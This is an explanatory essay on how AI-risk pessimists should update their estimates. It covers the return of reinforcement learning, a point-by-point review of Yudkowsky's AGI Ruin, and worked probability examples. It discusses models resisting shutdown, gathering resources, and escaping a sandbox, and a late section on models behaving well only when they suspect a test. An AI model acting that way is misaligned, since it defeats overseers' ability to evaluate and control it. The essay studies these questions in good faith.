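Early language models learned almost everything by predicting human text, and developers then added a little reinforcement learning. *Success without dignity*, an essay by a moderate, explains why this balance looked favorable. Prediction gives a model many humanlike concepts, and limited reinforcement learning gives it few chances to discover that deceiving or overpowering its supervisors would earn a higher score. The essay also includes a guess that the situation would get worse.

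It did. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on environments for reinforcement learning, which are practice tasks with some way of scoring the result. The Anthropic researcher's main worry is about long tasks of this kind. A model that has to succeed over weeks or months may earn more reward if it gathers resources and avoids being switched off, and training would then strengthen exactly the habits that pessimists fear. (The researcher gives each specific route to catastrophe less than an even chance.)

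*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* says that people at MIRI doubted whether AI could transform the economy without also acquiring dangerous abilities. The essay takes language models as evidence that it can, and that the first systems to change the world might be quite dumb in many ways. A comment below the essay grants that this reason for optimism weakens as reinforcement learning becomes more important. Another says that most of the risk comes from the superintelligences that would follow a few years later, so safe early systems help only if people use them to prepare.

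Pessimists were right, by their own standards, to count the return of reinforcement learning as bad news. Yudkowsky had already said he considered models trained on human text better than minds produced by ruthless selection, and training on rewards moves AI partly back toward selection. But anyone who expected this change had less reason to raise their estimate when it came. Suppose a moderate in 2022 thought reinforcement learning was 80 percent likely to return, and put the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent if it did and 40 percent if it didn't. Their overall estimate was then 56 percent, and the return of reinforcement learning should have raised it by only 4 percentage points.

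One researcher also became slightly less worried about fast progress when OpenAI's first reasoning models came out, because the gains from reinforcement learning spread to other skills less than expected. Pessimists who would worry more if the gains were broad should worry less when they are narrow. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that training on a wider range of tasks will produce broader gains, as it did when language models moved from narrow collections of text to the whole internet.

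### *AGI Ruin* four years later

In 2026, a writer who isn't an alignment researcher compared the 43 points of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI published in 2022, with current models. The writer still agrees with most of the points but came away less impressed by Yudkowsky than before. Readers answered many of the writer's objections.

| Claim in *AGI Ruin* | Why the writer thinks it failed | What defenders answer |
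|---|---|---|
| People can't simply decide not to build powerful AI | Yudkowsky and Soares now call for a treaty, and governments could enforce one | He said restraint would only delay the danger, since building AI keeps getting easier |
| Skills for tasks people want carry over to tasks they don't want | Training on software improves software skills much faster than others | An AI able to do useful alignment research would also be able to do harm |
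| People can't fully check the plans of an AI that outdoes them | A model beat the writer at security research but could explain all its work | A hostile AI wouldn't explain itself honestly, and a bigger plan might take years to check |
| A capable AI will resist correction | Agents accept new instructions in the middle of a task | Today's agents aren't coherent enough to have goals worth protecting |

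The defenders are right about the first claim, because the next sentence in *AGI Ruin* allows for delay. On the second claim, the two sides are partly discussing different tasks. The writer means narrow jobs that would help with safety, such as spotting when a model cheats on a test. The defenders point out that software engineering is one of the skills pessimists would rather AI didn't have, and that models have improved at it faster than at the conceptual research that alignment needs. The writer's remark about security research dates from April 2026 and may not hold for the stronger models released since.

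The last claim matters most for the estimated probability of catastrophe. Soares and his colleagues spent years on the mathematics of why an agent would resist being switched off. The writer says that none of the failures described in older explanations of the problem has appeared in practical use, but doesn't conclude that none ever will. One reader replied that danger might stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise steeply, even if the models improved at a constant rate.

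That may be how the danger grows, but the quiet years are still evidence unless the pessimist was sure they would be quiet. Suppose a pessimist whose estimate was 0.90 thought that worrying resistance would have appeared by now with probability 0.2 if AI is heading for catastrophe, and 0.05 if it isn't. Seeing it would have raised their estimate to 0.97, so not seeing it should lower their estimate to 0.88.

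The writer's broader complaint is that Yudkowsky's arguments depend on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful," which no present model ever satisfies. The writer thinks Paul Christiano's 2022 reply anticipated a good deal of what followed. Christiano expected developers to train AI on many short tasks, and he expected the first big gains in science to come from people working closely with AI tools. If two people disagree about alignment and one of them keeps forecasting AI better, that is some evidence for his view of alignment. The evidence here is weak because forecasting AI and judging alignment are different skills, and because Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on their bet about the Mathematical Olympiad.

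Some readers defend the list as an exercise in security thinking, which tries to name everything that could go wrong without predicting that all of it will. That is a fair reading, but a near-certain estimate of catastrophe still depends on how likely the items are. Each item that fails to appear when it had a real chance to should therefore lower the estimate a little.

### Good behavior from a model that suspects a test

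Good behavior is harder to interpret when a model may have detected that it is being observed. Suppose a developer tests two models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The older model breaks out in 40 percent of scenarios and the newer one in 4 percent, but the newer model's output also often includes statements that it might be in a test.

A pessimist who took the 40 percent as a bad sign has to take the 4 percent as a better one. How much better depends on whether the model suspected a test. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.90 that a model has dangerous goals. They think a safe model would stay inside the sandbox in 99 percent of scenarios and a dangerous one in 60 percent, unless the dangerous model suspects a test, in which case it behaves exactly like a safe one. The table shows their credence after the model stays inside in one scenario.

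| How often a dangerous model suspects a test | Chance that it stays inside | Credence that the model is dangerous afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.60 | 0.845 |
| Half the time | 0.795 | 0.878 |
| 96 percent of the time | 0.974 | 0.899 |
| Always | 0.99 | 0.900 |

Suspicion reduces the fall in the estimate from more than 5 points to almost nothing, but it never makes good behavior raise the estimate. Good behavior would raise it only if a dangerous model were more likely to stay inside than a safe one, perhaps because safe models are careless and dangerous ones are careful. Someone could believe this, but they would then have to count the older model's escapes as evidence of safety.

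If dangerous models are more likely than safe ones to wonder whether someone is testing them, frequent suspicion should raise a pessimist's estimate, and it could outweigh the good behavior. By the same reasoning, rare suspicion should have lowered the estimate. But safe models may be suspicious just as often, since their training data includes a great deal about AI evaluations and many test scenarios look artificial.

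Suspicion could account for the whole improvement. If the newer model broke out as often as the older one when it didn't suspect a test, and never when it did suspect one, then suspicion in 90 percent of scenarios would lower the rate from 40 percent to 4. This worst case assumes that the older model never suspected a test and that suspicion always prevents a breakout, but a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily act on it. If a third model seldom suspected a test and broke out as rarely as the newer one, better training would probably explain at least part of the improvement.

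The table below returns to the four developments and compares what pessimists said or implied before each one with how they read it afterwards.

| Development | Direction before | Direction after | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models grasp human values | Difficulty in specifying values was a reason for alarm, so ease should reassure | Small concessions, but no stated fall in the estimate | Only in part |
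| Models write readable reasoning | Slightly reassuring | Slightly reassuring, with growing doubts | Yes |
| Interpretability makes modest progress | Easy transparency would be very reassuring, but is unlikely | Little change, since transparency is still hard | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning returns | Learning from human text is safer than ruthless selection | More alarming | Yes |
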